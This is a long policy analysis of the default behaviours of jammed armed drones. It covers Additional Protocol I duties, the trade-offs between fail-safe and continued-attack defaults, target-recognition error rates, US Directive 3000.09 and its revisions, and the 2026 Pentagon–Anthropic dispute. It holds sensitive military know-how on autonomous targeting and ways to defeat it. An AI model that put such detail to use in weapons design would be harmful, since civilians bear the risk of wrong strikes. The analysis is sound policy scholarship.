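The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be directed at one. Even an attack on a valid target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

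These rules depend largely on what planners could expect at the time. A drone that misses a military target because of a jammer nobody knew about is not necessarily part of an indiscriminate attack. But Ukraine had announced its radio dome a month before 2 December. If Russian planners expected their drones to lose all guidance over Kyiv and strike whatever was below, they were using a weapon they could not direct at a military objective in those conditions. Beskrestnov's account would therefore replace an accusation of deliberate attacks on civilians with one of indiscriminate attacks, which the treaty also forbids.

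Russia would have a better legal defence if each drone had a valid target and a reasonable chance of hitting it. Substations that power arms plants can be military objectives, though not automatically. But if planners expect two out of ten drones to hit a substation and eight to land in the streets around it, they can't count the eight as accidents. They have to weigh the civilian harm from all ten against the value of damaging the substation.

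Article 57 also requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that no longer receives commands. One view is that this doesn't make the drone illegal, since shells and many missiles can't be recalled either and the treaty doesn't ban them. On this view, the planners have to do more before launch, such as choosing a fixed target that is unlikely to change. The opposing view is that a drone's default is a choice of method, so the planners need a good reason to set a drone to attack after losing its link if it could have come down harmlessly instead.

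Much then depends on the word "feasible", which states generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. An army could argue that a fail-safe default isn't feasible if the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. That argument has some force for a drone that finishes a strike on a parked missile launcher, but much less for one that strikes at random over a city, because the army gains little from continuing the attack and the people below are mostly civilians.

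### The defender's legal duties

Defenders also have duties under Article 58, which requires each side to protect the civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations "to the maximum extent feasible". Each side should try to move them away from military objectives, avoid placing those objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions.

Jamming can count as one of those precautions because it stops drones from reaching their targets. But it could also create a danger if the defender knows that the jammed drones will dive into housing. The treaty was written long before drones like these existed, and it doesn't settle whether the protection or the danger matters more.

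The strict rules on proportionality in Articles 51 and 57 apply to attacks, which the treaty defines as acts of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. Shooting down a drone with a missile probably fits that definition, so the missile crew should consider where the debris will fall. Jamming fits less clearly, because blocking a signal isn't normally violence. However, Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which would include jamming.

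The defender's responsibility increases with its control over where the drone lands. A defender that used false signals to steer a drone away from a barracks and into a particular apartment block would have chosen the victims. A jammer only takes away the drone's guidance. Beskrestnov says Ukrainian electronic warfare can't bring a Shahed down or direct it to a specific area, although the Institute for the Study of War reported in 2024 that Ukraine could make some Shaheds land or change course.

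One side's violation doesn't release the other from its duty to limit harm to civilians. Russia would still have that duty if Ukraine put a military site in a crowded district, and Russia's use of drones that strike at random would not free Ukraine from it. But the main responsibility for a random strike stays with the side that launched an armed drone knowing it might lose its guidance.

### Should a defender go on jamming?

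For a defender that wants to save lives, whether to jam depends on what the drones would hit without jamming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten drones get past the guns and jamming scatters them. Six fall on open ground and four hit occupied places, killing two people each.

| Intended target | Deaths without jamming | Deaths with jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical substation | 2 | 8 |
| Apartment blocks | 50 | 8 |

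Jamming saves the substation but leads to six deaths if the drones are heading for a substation, and it saves 42 lives if they are heading for apartment blocks. A defender usually won't know which target the drones are heading for, but with these numbers, jamming saves lives on average if more than one raid in eight is aimed at apartment blocks. So jamming is easiest to justify against an enemy that targets civilians, and hardest against one that hits isolated military sites accurately.

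Losing the substation could also kill people. Last winter, parts of Kyiv went without heating, electricity or other basic services for weeks. If losing the substation would lead to more than six deaths from cold or failed medical equipment, the defender should jam even when it knows the target, though this would still put people in one district at risk to protect people in another.

Other defenders have faced the same choice. In 1944 British intelligence used double agents to mislead Germany about where its V-1 flying bombs were landing, so that more of them would fall short of central London. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, objected to putting some Londoners at risk to protect others, but the deception continued. During the Falklands War in 1982, British warships fired clouds of metal-coated strips to confuse two Argentine Exocet missiles. The missiles instead hit the merchant ship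 Atlantic Conveyor, killing 12 people. The warships' crews probably had no time to work out where the missiles would go next.

The best alternative is to shoot the drones down, preferably before they reach the city. Ukraine makes its own jammers but imports the missiles that work best against Shaheds. Jet-powered drones are also harder to stop. Ukraine stopped a smaller share of them than of other drones three nights in a row, according to Vivdych's *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (2026). Germany promised Ukraine more air defence missiles after the attack, as Euronews reported in *Берлин вызвал посла России и пообещал Украине дополнительные ракеты ПВО* (2026). Until Ukraine has enough missiles, turning off the domes would probably let more drones reach the bridges and power stations they were hitting before.

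A defender can also start jamming well outside the city, which gives drones more time to drift off course. Some may then come down in fields, though a drone with working image navigation would fly on. Shelters help wherever the drones land. The German Embassy's staff were in the basement during the attack, and none was hurt. A city that knows its jammers may scatter strikes has an extra reason to warn people in every district, including those far from likely targets.

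### Could scattered strikes deter jamming?

In the example of 100 drones, a continuing default sometimes deters the defender from jamming, because jamming would do the defender more harm than it prevents. Random strikes on the defender's cities could in theory add to that harm. A government might rather lose a radar station than have drones fall on apartment blocks.

There is no sign that this has happened in Ukraine. Beskrestnov responded to the attack by pointing to the need for missiles, and did not suggest that Ukraine turn off its jammers. That was only hours after the attack, so Ukraine may yet change its mind. But it has good reasons to keep jamming, because it can't trust Russia to spare civilians if it stops, and most Ukrainians would presumably blame Russia for the deaths, not their own jammers.

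For deterrence to work, the defender also has to know what the drones will do when jammed. Russia hasn't announced such a default, and its ambassador questioned whether a Russian drone had damaged the embassy area.

An open threat would also cause legal problems. An army may lawfully tell an enemy that jamming is pointless because the drones will hit their approved military target anyway. But a warning that jammed drones would fall on the enemy's cities would deter jamming only through fear of civilian deaths. Article 51 forbids threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, as well as the indiscriminate attacks that would carry out the threat. A default of continuing the attack can therefore deter jamming lawfully only if the drones remain accurate without their signals.

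## Are there workable defaults between giving up and attacking at will?

Designers can choose defaults between giving up when jammed and attacking whatever the drone finds. They can let the drone continue attacking only certain targets, within a set area or for a limited time. They can also make it wait for its link to return, or vary its response so that the enemy can't predict what it will do. All of these options leave the enemy something to gain from jamming, and most leave some risk of a mistaken strike.

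### Abort functions need a link

Many of the weapons that need such a default are loitering munitions, one-way attack drones that can circle while an operator looks for a target. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired. The makers of most models advertised that a person authorises each strike, watches it over a two-way link and can abort it.

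The American Switchblade 600 has a "wave-off" function for breaking off an attack if non-combatants are too close to the target, according to Seapower's *AeroVironment Unveils Improved Version of Switchblade One-Way Attack Drone*. AeroVironment's datasheet for a newer version, *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2026), also lists a way to recommit to the attack afterwards. The operator of an Israeli Hero-400 can abort, attack again, or disarm the drone and bring it back, according to UVision's *Hero 400* (2025). In a notice to manufacturers, the US Army asked for similar controls on a small missile, Janes reported.

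None of these functions works once an enemy has jammed the uplink. The drone then follows its default, and manufacturers describe that default less often than the abort button. Bode and Watts found that gaps in public data made it hard to judge how much control operators really have.

The Danish company Nordic Wing has been unusually clear about when its Raptor 2 attack drone abandons a mission. The drone destroys itself in the air if it loses its uplink for a prolonged period, can't acquire its target, runs low on power or suffers a critical failure, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*. Sweden has ordered it for delivery in 2027, so at least one army has accepted an attack drone that an enemy could, in principle, destroy by jamming it for long enough.

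### Finishing an attack on a pre-selected target

The most common compromise lets a jammed drone attack only what its operator has already selected. The Bolt-M, a small loitering munition made by the American company Anduril, can keep steering towards its target if it loses contact during an attack, company officials told DefenseScoop. Anduril delivered more than 250 to the US Marine Corps during testing, according to TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program*. The German company Helsing's HX-2 also keeps tracking its target without a link, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*.

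According to TWZ's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective*, this default, like the terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones, helps against short-range jammers, including those mounted on the target vehicle, and when a building blocks a diving drone's signal. An enemy can still stop the attack by jamming the drone before the operator has found a target.

The software also has to be installed on the drone. According to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*, jamming disrupted contact with the operators in Ukrainian trials of the HX-2, and the test drones lacked some planned functions. Helsing rejected several conclusions in the German military document that the report was based on.

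Civilians can also approach the target after the operator has selected it. In the 20 seconds that a drone may need for its final approach, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 metres and a car at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres, so a car that was outside the operator's picture could be beside the target at impact. The operator could call off the attack over a working link, but if the link is lost, only software could do so, and it would have to tell civilians from soldiers through a shaking camera. If the software broke off the attack whenever it saw a human figure, the enemy could protect its tanks by placing mannequins near them.

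When the target is moving, smoke, trees or a passing truck can make tracking software lose it or switch to another object. A cautious design would then end the attack, which gives the enemy a reason to combine jamming with smoke.

### Searching a set area for a set time

A drone can also search for its own targets within limits that a person sets, then disarm or destroy itself. In January 2026 a small BAE Systems drone did the searching part at a Swedish test range. Software from Scaleout found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and had the drone drop an explosive on it. People set the limits, and a standby pilot never had to step in, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. The drone kept its link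 throughout, so the test didn't show what would happen under jamming.

Time limits make sense for pre-selected targets too. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that an operator's approval of a target expire after a period that suits the mission. Bode and Watts want limits on time and area, and a ban on loitering munitions operating autonomously in populated places.

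A useful area may be small. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and sees a strip 200 metres wide can search about 3.3 square kilometres in ten minutes. An enemy that works out the limits can move its vehicles outside the area or hide them until the time runs out.

The drone also needs an accurate position. Suppose a person allows it to attack inside a square 2 km wide, but jamming of its satellite navigation means its estimated position could be off by up to 350 metres. To be certain of staying inside, it has to keep its estimated position at least 350 metres from every edge, which leaves a square 1.3 km wide, 42% of the original area. Spoofing, which feeds the drone false satellite signals, is worse because the drone could search the wrong village while its software reports that it is inside the square. Spoofing can also give the drone the wrong time, so the time limit needs a separate onboard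 clock.

### What the rules for mines suggest about disarming

A drone that comes down with a live warhead endangers whoever finds it. Mines pose the same danger, and governments have already agreed limits for some of them. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99 out of every 100 of those.

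A drone needs a backup in case its self-destruct fails. If an army loses 10,000 armed drones to jamming and 10% fail to self-destruct, 1,000 live warheads come down. A backup that disables 99% of those would leave ten live. Clearance teams would still have to treat all 1,000 as live, because a disabled warhead contains the same explosive and looks the same from outside.

The time limits for mines are far too long for drones. Thirty days may suit a mine, which stays in one place, but a searching drone can cross several villages in ten minutes. Self-destruction in the air also drops fragments on whoever is below. The US Department of Defense guide recommends self-destruct methods that leave no unexploded ordnance, but a designer may have to choose between an explosion over a town and a warhead that somebody has to find and clear.

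Disarming and returning avoids both problems if the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, reliably becomes safe again. The people who recover the drone have to trust that it has. In *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, a report for NATO's munitions safety centre, Breiner and Ferran (2024) found that no existing safety programme suited these weapons well, partly because crews can retrieve and reuse them.

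The history of mine rules also gives reason not to rely on timers. The 1997 Ottawa Convention banned all anti-personnel mines, including those that deactivate themselves. A timer limits how long a weapon is dangerous, but it doesn't help the weapon distinguish a soldier from a child during that time.

### Attacking only certain equipment

Limiting a drone to attacking certain equipment works best when that equipment is easy to recognise and civilians don't own it. The Harpy, for example, attacks radars and needs no link to an operator, so jamming its communications would not stop it. The enemy can switch off its radars, but then it can't use them to find aircraft, and that is often the result the attacker wants.

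Recognising vehicles by camera is much harder, especially where most vehicles are civilian. Suppose an area contains two tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. If the software recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, it will on average pick out 1.8 tanks and two civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets would be civilian.

Concern about such mistakes may explain how Ukraine intended to use the HX-2. Janes reported, based on information from Helsing, that the drone could still search for, identify and attack targets with its link broken. But Janes also reported a statement that Ukraine would not use the drone's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens. Calibre Defence reports that Helsing leaves the decision to attack to humans.

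Restricting the type of target also protects civilians only if that type is military. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), its software had learned to recognise propane tanks, and it was attacking those at a petrol station. It missed the tanks and hit a wall. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so the drone had no radio link to jam, but a drone that switched to the same software when jammed could attack the same kind of target.

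Investigators examined wrecks from several attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, which had earlier found no autonomous systems on the battlefield in Ukraine, called the drone's computer chip the best proof that Russia was testing such systems. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that the object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable. An enemy that can read a drone's target description doesn't have to guess which decoys would fool the drone.

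### Waiting for the link to return

Waiting is the mildest compromise, and unarmed drones already use it. Under *Air Force Lost Link Mission*, a set of American flight procedures, a Shadow reconnaissance drone that loses communications goes to a holding point and waits for the link to return. If it doesn't, the drone goes to a recovery point and lands. According to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, users can set the company's drones to hold, return, land or end the flight, with a 60-second timer by default.

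Where the drone waits matters as much as how long it waits. If jamming covers a strip 2 km wide, a drone flying straight across at 25 metres per second gets through in 80 seconds, so a 60-second timer would run out too early. A drone that circles inside the strip may never get its link back, and it is an easy target. Flying back to the last place where the link worked is often better, if the drone still knows where that was.

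A drone that waits also needs a default for when the wait ends. The US Department of Defense guide recommends that an uncrewed system enter a safe state after losing communications for a set time. But elsewhere the guide considers an armed weapon to be in a safe state while it is engaging a target, so the advice doesn't always mean stopping the attack.

Regaining the link is also risky. The guide describes a drone that receives an order to fire just before losing contact and turning for home. If the link comes back ten minutes later, that order may no longer make sense, so the guide advises designers to consider limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid.

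An enemy could also switch its jammer on and off to control when a drone may attack. In the Modern War Institute article that proposed cutting a weapon's permissions when its information gets worse, independent researcher Burak Oktenli also gives a rule for restoring them: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A drone would need lasting good data, confirmation from another sensor or a new order to regain permission to attack. Until then, it could still navigate, follow a target or relay messages.

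But an enemy can exploit a slow recovery. If a drone needs ten seconds of clean signal before it may attack again, jamming for one second in every ten will keep it harmless. Short bursts also save power and make the jammer harder to locate. Requiring a new order from the operator is better than using a timer here, because nine clean seconds should be enough to send a still picture and receive a decision.

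### Varying the response

A designer could make jammed drones less predictable to the enemy by programming each one to continue its attack with a probability between 0 and 1. This helps the owner only if it changes what the enemy does. Otherwise, the owner does best if every drone continues when continuing is worthwhile on average, and none does when it isn't.

In the earlier example with 100 drones, when jamming costs 30V, the enemy stops jamming if it expects more than two thirds of the drones to keep attacking after losing their links. Programming 70% to do so would therefore deter jamming as well as programming all of them. If ten drones then lost their links by accident, programming 70% instead of all would reduce their wrong strikes from an average of 0.5 per raid to 0.35, and their valid hits from 3 to 2.1.

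Attacking at random works only if the enemy knows roughly what the probability of attack is and believes it. It would also be hard for a commander to justify after a wrong strike, because only a random number would explain why one drone attacked while another went home.

There seems to be no public example of an armed drone that decides at random whether to attack. A mixed fleet can create similar uncertainty for the enemy while each drone's behaviour remains predictable to the people who launch it. Ukraine flies some FPV drones with ordinary radios, some with fibre-optic cables and some with terminal guidance, and a Russian jamming crew may not know which kind is coming.

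### Comparing four defaults

The invented rates, given per jammed drone, illustrate how the choice depends on how much the owner loses from a wrong strike. As before, a valid hit is worth V to the owner and a wrong one is a loss of L. "Locked target" means finishing an attack on a pre-selected target, and a bounded search is limited in area and time.

| Default | Valid hits | Wrong hits | Value to the owner | Best when |
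|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | 0 | 0 | 0 | L is above 25V |
| Locked target | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25V − 0.01L | L is between 1.25V and 25V |
| Bounded search | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30V − 0.05L | L is between V/3 and 1.25V |
| Open search | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35V − 0.20L | L is below V/3 |

The limits in the last column come from comparing neighbouring rows:

- Open search gains 0.05V more than bounded search but costs 0.15L more, so it is better only if L is below 0.05V ÷ 0.15, or V/3.
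- Bounded search gains 0.05V more than a locked target and costs 0.04L more, so it is better only if L is below 0.05V ÷ 0.04, or 1.25V.
- A locked target beats returning home if L is below 0.25V ÷ 0.01, or 25V.

If a valid hit is worth V and a wrong strike does 10V of harm, attacking only a locked target gains an average of 0.15V per drone, while a bounded search loses 0.2V and an open search loses 1.65V. The bounded search has the same rates as the continuing fleet in the earlier example, which did better than returning home as long as a wrong strike did less than 6V of harm. When drones can also be limited to a locked target, the bounded search is the best choice only if that harm is below 1.25V.

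Locked targets also provide most of the deterrence against jamming. If 100 drones would score 50 hits without jamming, and they return when jammed, the enemy jams whenever jamming costs less than 50V. Ignoring any effect of wrong hits on the enemy, that limit falls to 25V for locked targets, 20V for bounded search and 15V for open search. Letting the drones choose their own targets therefore adds little deterrence beyond letting them finish attacks that people have ordered.

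These results depend heavily on the wrong-hit rates, which nobody has published for any of the four defaults. If a locked target produced 0.05 wrong hits instead of 0.01, bounded search would do better at every value of L. Wrong-hit rates can't be worked out from published hit rates. Shield AI's president says that munitions with its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. That figure doesn't show what the rest hit or how many of the munitions were jammed.

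Measuring a low error rate takes many attacks. After 20 jammed attacks without a wrong hit, the true rate could be as high as 14%. An army would need about 300 attacks in a row without a wrong hit to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and it would have to find out what every drone hit. Ukraine and Russia launch enough drones to collect such data, but much of the evidence is behind enemy lines.

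### When the target scatters

The locked-target default does well in these figures partly because they are based on the assumption that the target is still there. That assumption may not hold for the scattered tank formation described by Just Security. If the tanks have split up in the 20 minutes since scouts saw them, and jamming has cut the swarm's links, nobody can choose new targets.

What the drones may do then depends on what the commander approved. If the commander approved a place, they hit an empty field. If the commander approved particular vehicles, the drones have to recognise them again, and T-72s look much alike. If the commander approved the formation as a group, they may search for tanks nearby, which turns the locked-target default into a search. Just Security says this would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice, even if the drones stayed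 within a set area. It is also unclear whether the commander would be responsible if their attacks then violated the laws of war.

Searching for tanks on an empty plain where every tank is hostile could be safer than a locked attack in a town. But the commander's knowledge of who is nearby gets less reliable with time. Tanks moving at 20 km/h could be anywhere within 6.7 km of their original position after 20 minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres. Searching all of it in ten minutes would take about 42 drones that can each cover 3.3 square kilometres in that time. After five minutes, the tanks could have moved at most 1.7 km, and the area would be about 9 square kilometres. Making an approval expire after five minutes instead of 20 therefore cuts the possible search area by a factor of 16.

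If scattering reduced valid hits on a locked target from 0.25 to 0.15 per drone and didn't change the other rates, bounded search would be best up to 3.75V instead of 1.25V, and returning home would be best above 15V instead of 25V. An army that mostly attacks moving vehicles therefore has a stronger reason to let its drones search than one that attacks bridges.

A second drone can reduce the need to search by keeping the target in view. Nordic Wing's Astero reconnaissance drone can follow a target and send its position and picture to up to three Raptors over an encrypted radio network, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The drones may be close enough together for that link to survive when the link to the operator fails. But Nordic Wing says a person confirms each handover, so jamming could still prevent the drones from switching to a new target.

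If nobody can update the target, the safest choice is to end the attack. The enemy keeps its tanks, but tanks hiding in separate woods can't attack as a formation, so the raid may still have achieved part of its purpose.

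## What have governments decided?

No government seems to have published a rule that an armed drone must stop attacking when an enemy jams it. The United States came closest with a 2012 rule that let a jammed drone finish an attack but not choose a new target. The US dropped that wording in 2023 but kept most of its effect. Other governments mostly state how far people should be involved in using force, and let armed forces and manufacturers decide what a jammed drone does by default.

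### The American rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, included a clause that dealt directly with jammed drones. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed or got worse, the weapons would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

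The clause restricted only the search for a new target. A drone could still return home, land, destroy itself, or fly on into a tank that its operator had marked. Even a weapon that searched for new targets could be approved. The clause was part of a list of uses that could go through ordinary approval, and a weapon meant for any other use needed three senior officials to agree, before development and again before fielding.

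The Department of Defense issued a new version in January 2023 without the clause. The new version still limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets an operator has selected, so a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails generally needs the senior review.

The deletion still makes a difference, because the 2012 clause required designers to prevent a particular behaviour, while the 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. A drone might lose its link while diving at a marked truck, then lose sight of the truck in smoke and lock onto a bus. Because nobody intended it to choose the bus, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The 2012 clause arguably required designers to rule this out, whereas the 2023 text requires them to make it acceptably rare, like any other fault.

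The new version also exempts more weapons from the senior review. The 2012 exemption for supervised weapons that choose their own targets covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles. The 2023 text adds supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, provided they target equipment, not people. A jammer could cut off supervision of a weapon on an uncrewed boat, and the directive contains no specific instruction for that case.

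### Why did the clause disappear?

There seems to be no public explanation for deleting the clause on lost communications. A Pentagon official briefed campaign groups five days after the new version of the directive came out. A review by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reports the official's reasons for several other changes, but gives no reason for this one. The drafters had removed the word "control" in one place because it raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and they had changed "shall" to "will" to follow the department's style guide.

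Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he gave several reasons for updating it. Directives come up for review every ten years, and many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed that the old one banned autonomous weapons. He also said the war in Ukraine had shown that weapons with AI were necessary, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

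Jamming therefore probably influenced the rewrite, but it may not be why the drafters deleted this clause. They may have thought it redundant, since the new text requires senior review of weapons with an autonomous mode whether or not their links have failed. That seems more likely, because the deletion gave designers little new freedom. Anyone who wanted jammed drones to hunt for targets would also have had to weaken the review.

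### Stopping when the time runs out

Under both versions of the directive, a weapon should finish its attack within a time that fits its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, the 2012 text says it must end the attack or "seek" further input from an operator before continuing. The 2023 text replaces "seek" with "obtain" and adds limits on the area and other conditions of the attack.

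The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the link is down. A designer might have argued that a jammed drone satisfied the 2012 wording by sending a request for input, even if nobody received it. Under the new wording, a jammed drone that can no longer finish within its limits has to stop, because it can't obtain input until the link returns.

Until then, the provision lets it continue. If a commander allows ten minutes for an attack and the link fails after four, the drone may continue for up to six more. The directive sets no maximum, so a commander who allowed two hours would give a jammed drone much longer. A commander could also make a working link one of the conditions, which would require the drone to stop as soon as it lost contact. The directive leaves much of the choice of default to the people planning the attack.

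The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons also doesn't define what counts as stopping an attack. A drone that flew home, landed or exploded over an empty field would seem to comply. The department's tests only have to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will stay within their limits. Human Rights Watch considers this weaker than the 2012 requirement to "ensure" it, but welcomed the new geographic limit.

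Those tests have to reflect an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures, which would include jamming. An autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review needs another review if the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially. Officials who approved a drone for use against a few short-range jammers might therefore have to review it again before sending it through a dense belt of them.

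### How much risk is acceptable?

The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those that jamming causes. In the 2023 version, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

This part of American policy comes closest to the argument about fail-safe defaults. A drone that abandons its attack whenever it loses its link makes no further strikes, wrong or valid. The directive allows designers to avoid this result but doesn't require them to, so an army could still buy drones that return home if they met its objectives.

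The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. In the earlier example, the continuing fleet made 5 wrong strikes for every 30 valid hits. Officials could cite the directive either to reject that rate because of the wrong strikes or to accept it because a fleet that returned home would hit nothing.

Human Rights Watch objects to the sentence because it may be right for some weapons never to engage targets. The group wants to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposals would probably allow a drone to finish an attack on a tank that an operator had marked seconds earlier, but they would forbid a jammed drone from searching for soldiers, however few mistakes it made. The group and the Pentagon therefore disagree mainly about drones that choose new targets.

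Human Rights Watch also worries that the new definition of an unintended engagement leaves out some indirect harm. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. The Pentagon official, however, said the aim was to broaden the definition. The change may not matter much for a jammed drone that misses a substation and hits the flats next door, because both versions also cover unacceptable collateral damage.

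### Is approval before launch enough?

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Horowitz argues a commander can exercise before launch. He says many people misread the directive as requiring a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike as it happens. His example of judgment before launch is a future air-to-air missile in an area without communications. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its software finds a target and steers into it. Nobody can override it after launch, which Horowitz says is also true of existing missiles.

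On this view, losing the link changes little, because people made the important decision earlier. The comparison works best for a short flight in an area with few civilians. Horowitz himself says it is easier to show that software can reliably target ships or aircraft than individual people, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight because it could meet so many situations. A small drone flying over a village poses a similar problem.

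Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" because it covers the physical act of preventing harm as well as the mental judgment. A commander may have exercised careful judgment before launch, but jamming removes the physical control needed to act on a change of mind. The directive doesn't settle the dispute, because it never defines an appropriate level of judgment. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, since the right level depends on the circumstances.

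In June 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive and said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz says the directive's drafters left those words out on purpose. With the right approvals, the directive allows a jammed American drone to choose a new target, which a strict rule requiring a human in the loop would forbid.

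### Have officials used the senior review?

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had needed the senior review, and in late 2022 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had, according to Human Rights Watch. At the 2023 briefing, the official declined to discuss individual weapons. The lack of reviews could mean that the United States was not developing weapons that required one, or that officials classified doubtful cases as semi-autonomous. Outsiders can't tell which, because there is no public list of decisions.

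Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon. It mentions that Whiplash, a plan for armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon. The American attack drones with published details are designed more cautiously than the directive requires. A person selects the target for the Switchblade 600 and the Bolt-M, so neither drone has to go through the senior review, even though both can finish an attack after losing contact, including under jamming.

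The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". An army whose drones were failing because of jamming would have an obvious reason to ask for one. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause leaves out that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews for all these weapons.

Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. LawAI, a law and AI research group, lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's notable provisions.

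### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised version, so the 2023 text is still the latest available.

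The order gives the drafters reasons both to allow jammed drones to keep attacking and to forbid it. It says that military AI must be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do that for a drone that has lost its link. But the order also says that no company or adversary may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American troops depend on. Read literally, this rules out a drone whose software ends its attack when an enemy jams it.

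The literal reading is probably too strong. The order suggests contract clauses for meeting the requirement, which would work against a supplier but not against a Russian jammer, and no army can guarantee that an enemy will never degrade its equipment. Still, officials who wanted drones to continue when jammed could quote the sentence in support.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons.

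The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start work by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command's mission is to quickly build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. It could strongly influence the defaults that American units use, regardless of the directive.

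### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the limits on lethal AI that senators proposed in June.

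Just Security's account of the dispute doesn't mention jamming, and the jamming argument would have applied poorly to Claude. Models that large normally run in data centres, so a drone would need a link to use one, and a jammer could cut that link. The drone would then have to rely on smaller software on board. Claude could still help people choose targets before launch, but jamming would give the Pentagon little reason to put it in charge of the attack itself.

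The dispute is more relevant to who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted to restrict how a customer used its product. Anduril's rule that an operator must approve each Altius attack is also, at least in part, a company's choice. If the Pentagon insists that suppliers can't restrict how it uses their AI, the limits on what a jammed drone may attack will depend more on the directive and on Congress.

### The bills in Congress

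The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require that operators be able to supervise weapons and intervene, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records could eventually be used to calculate error rates for jammed drones, which nobody has published.

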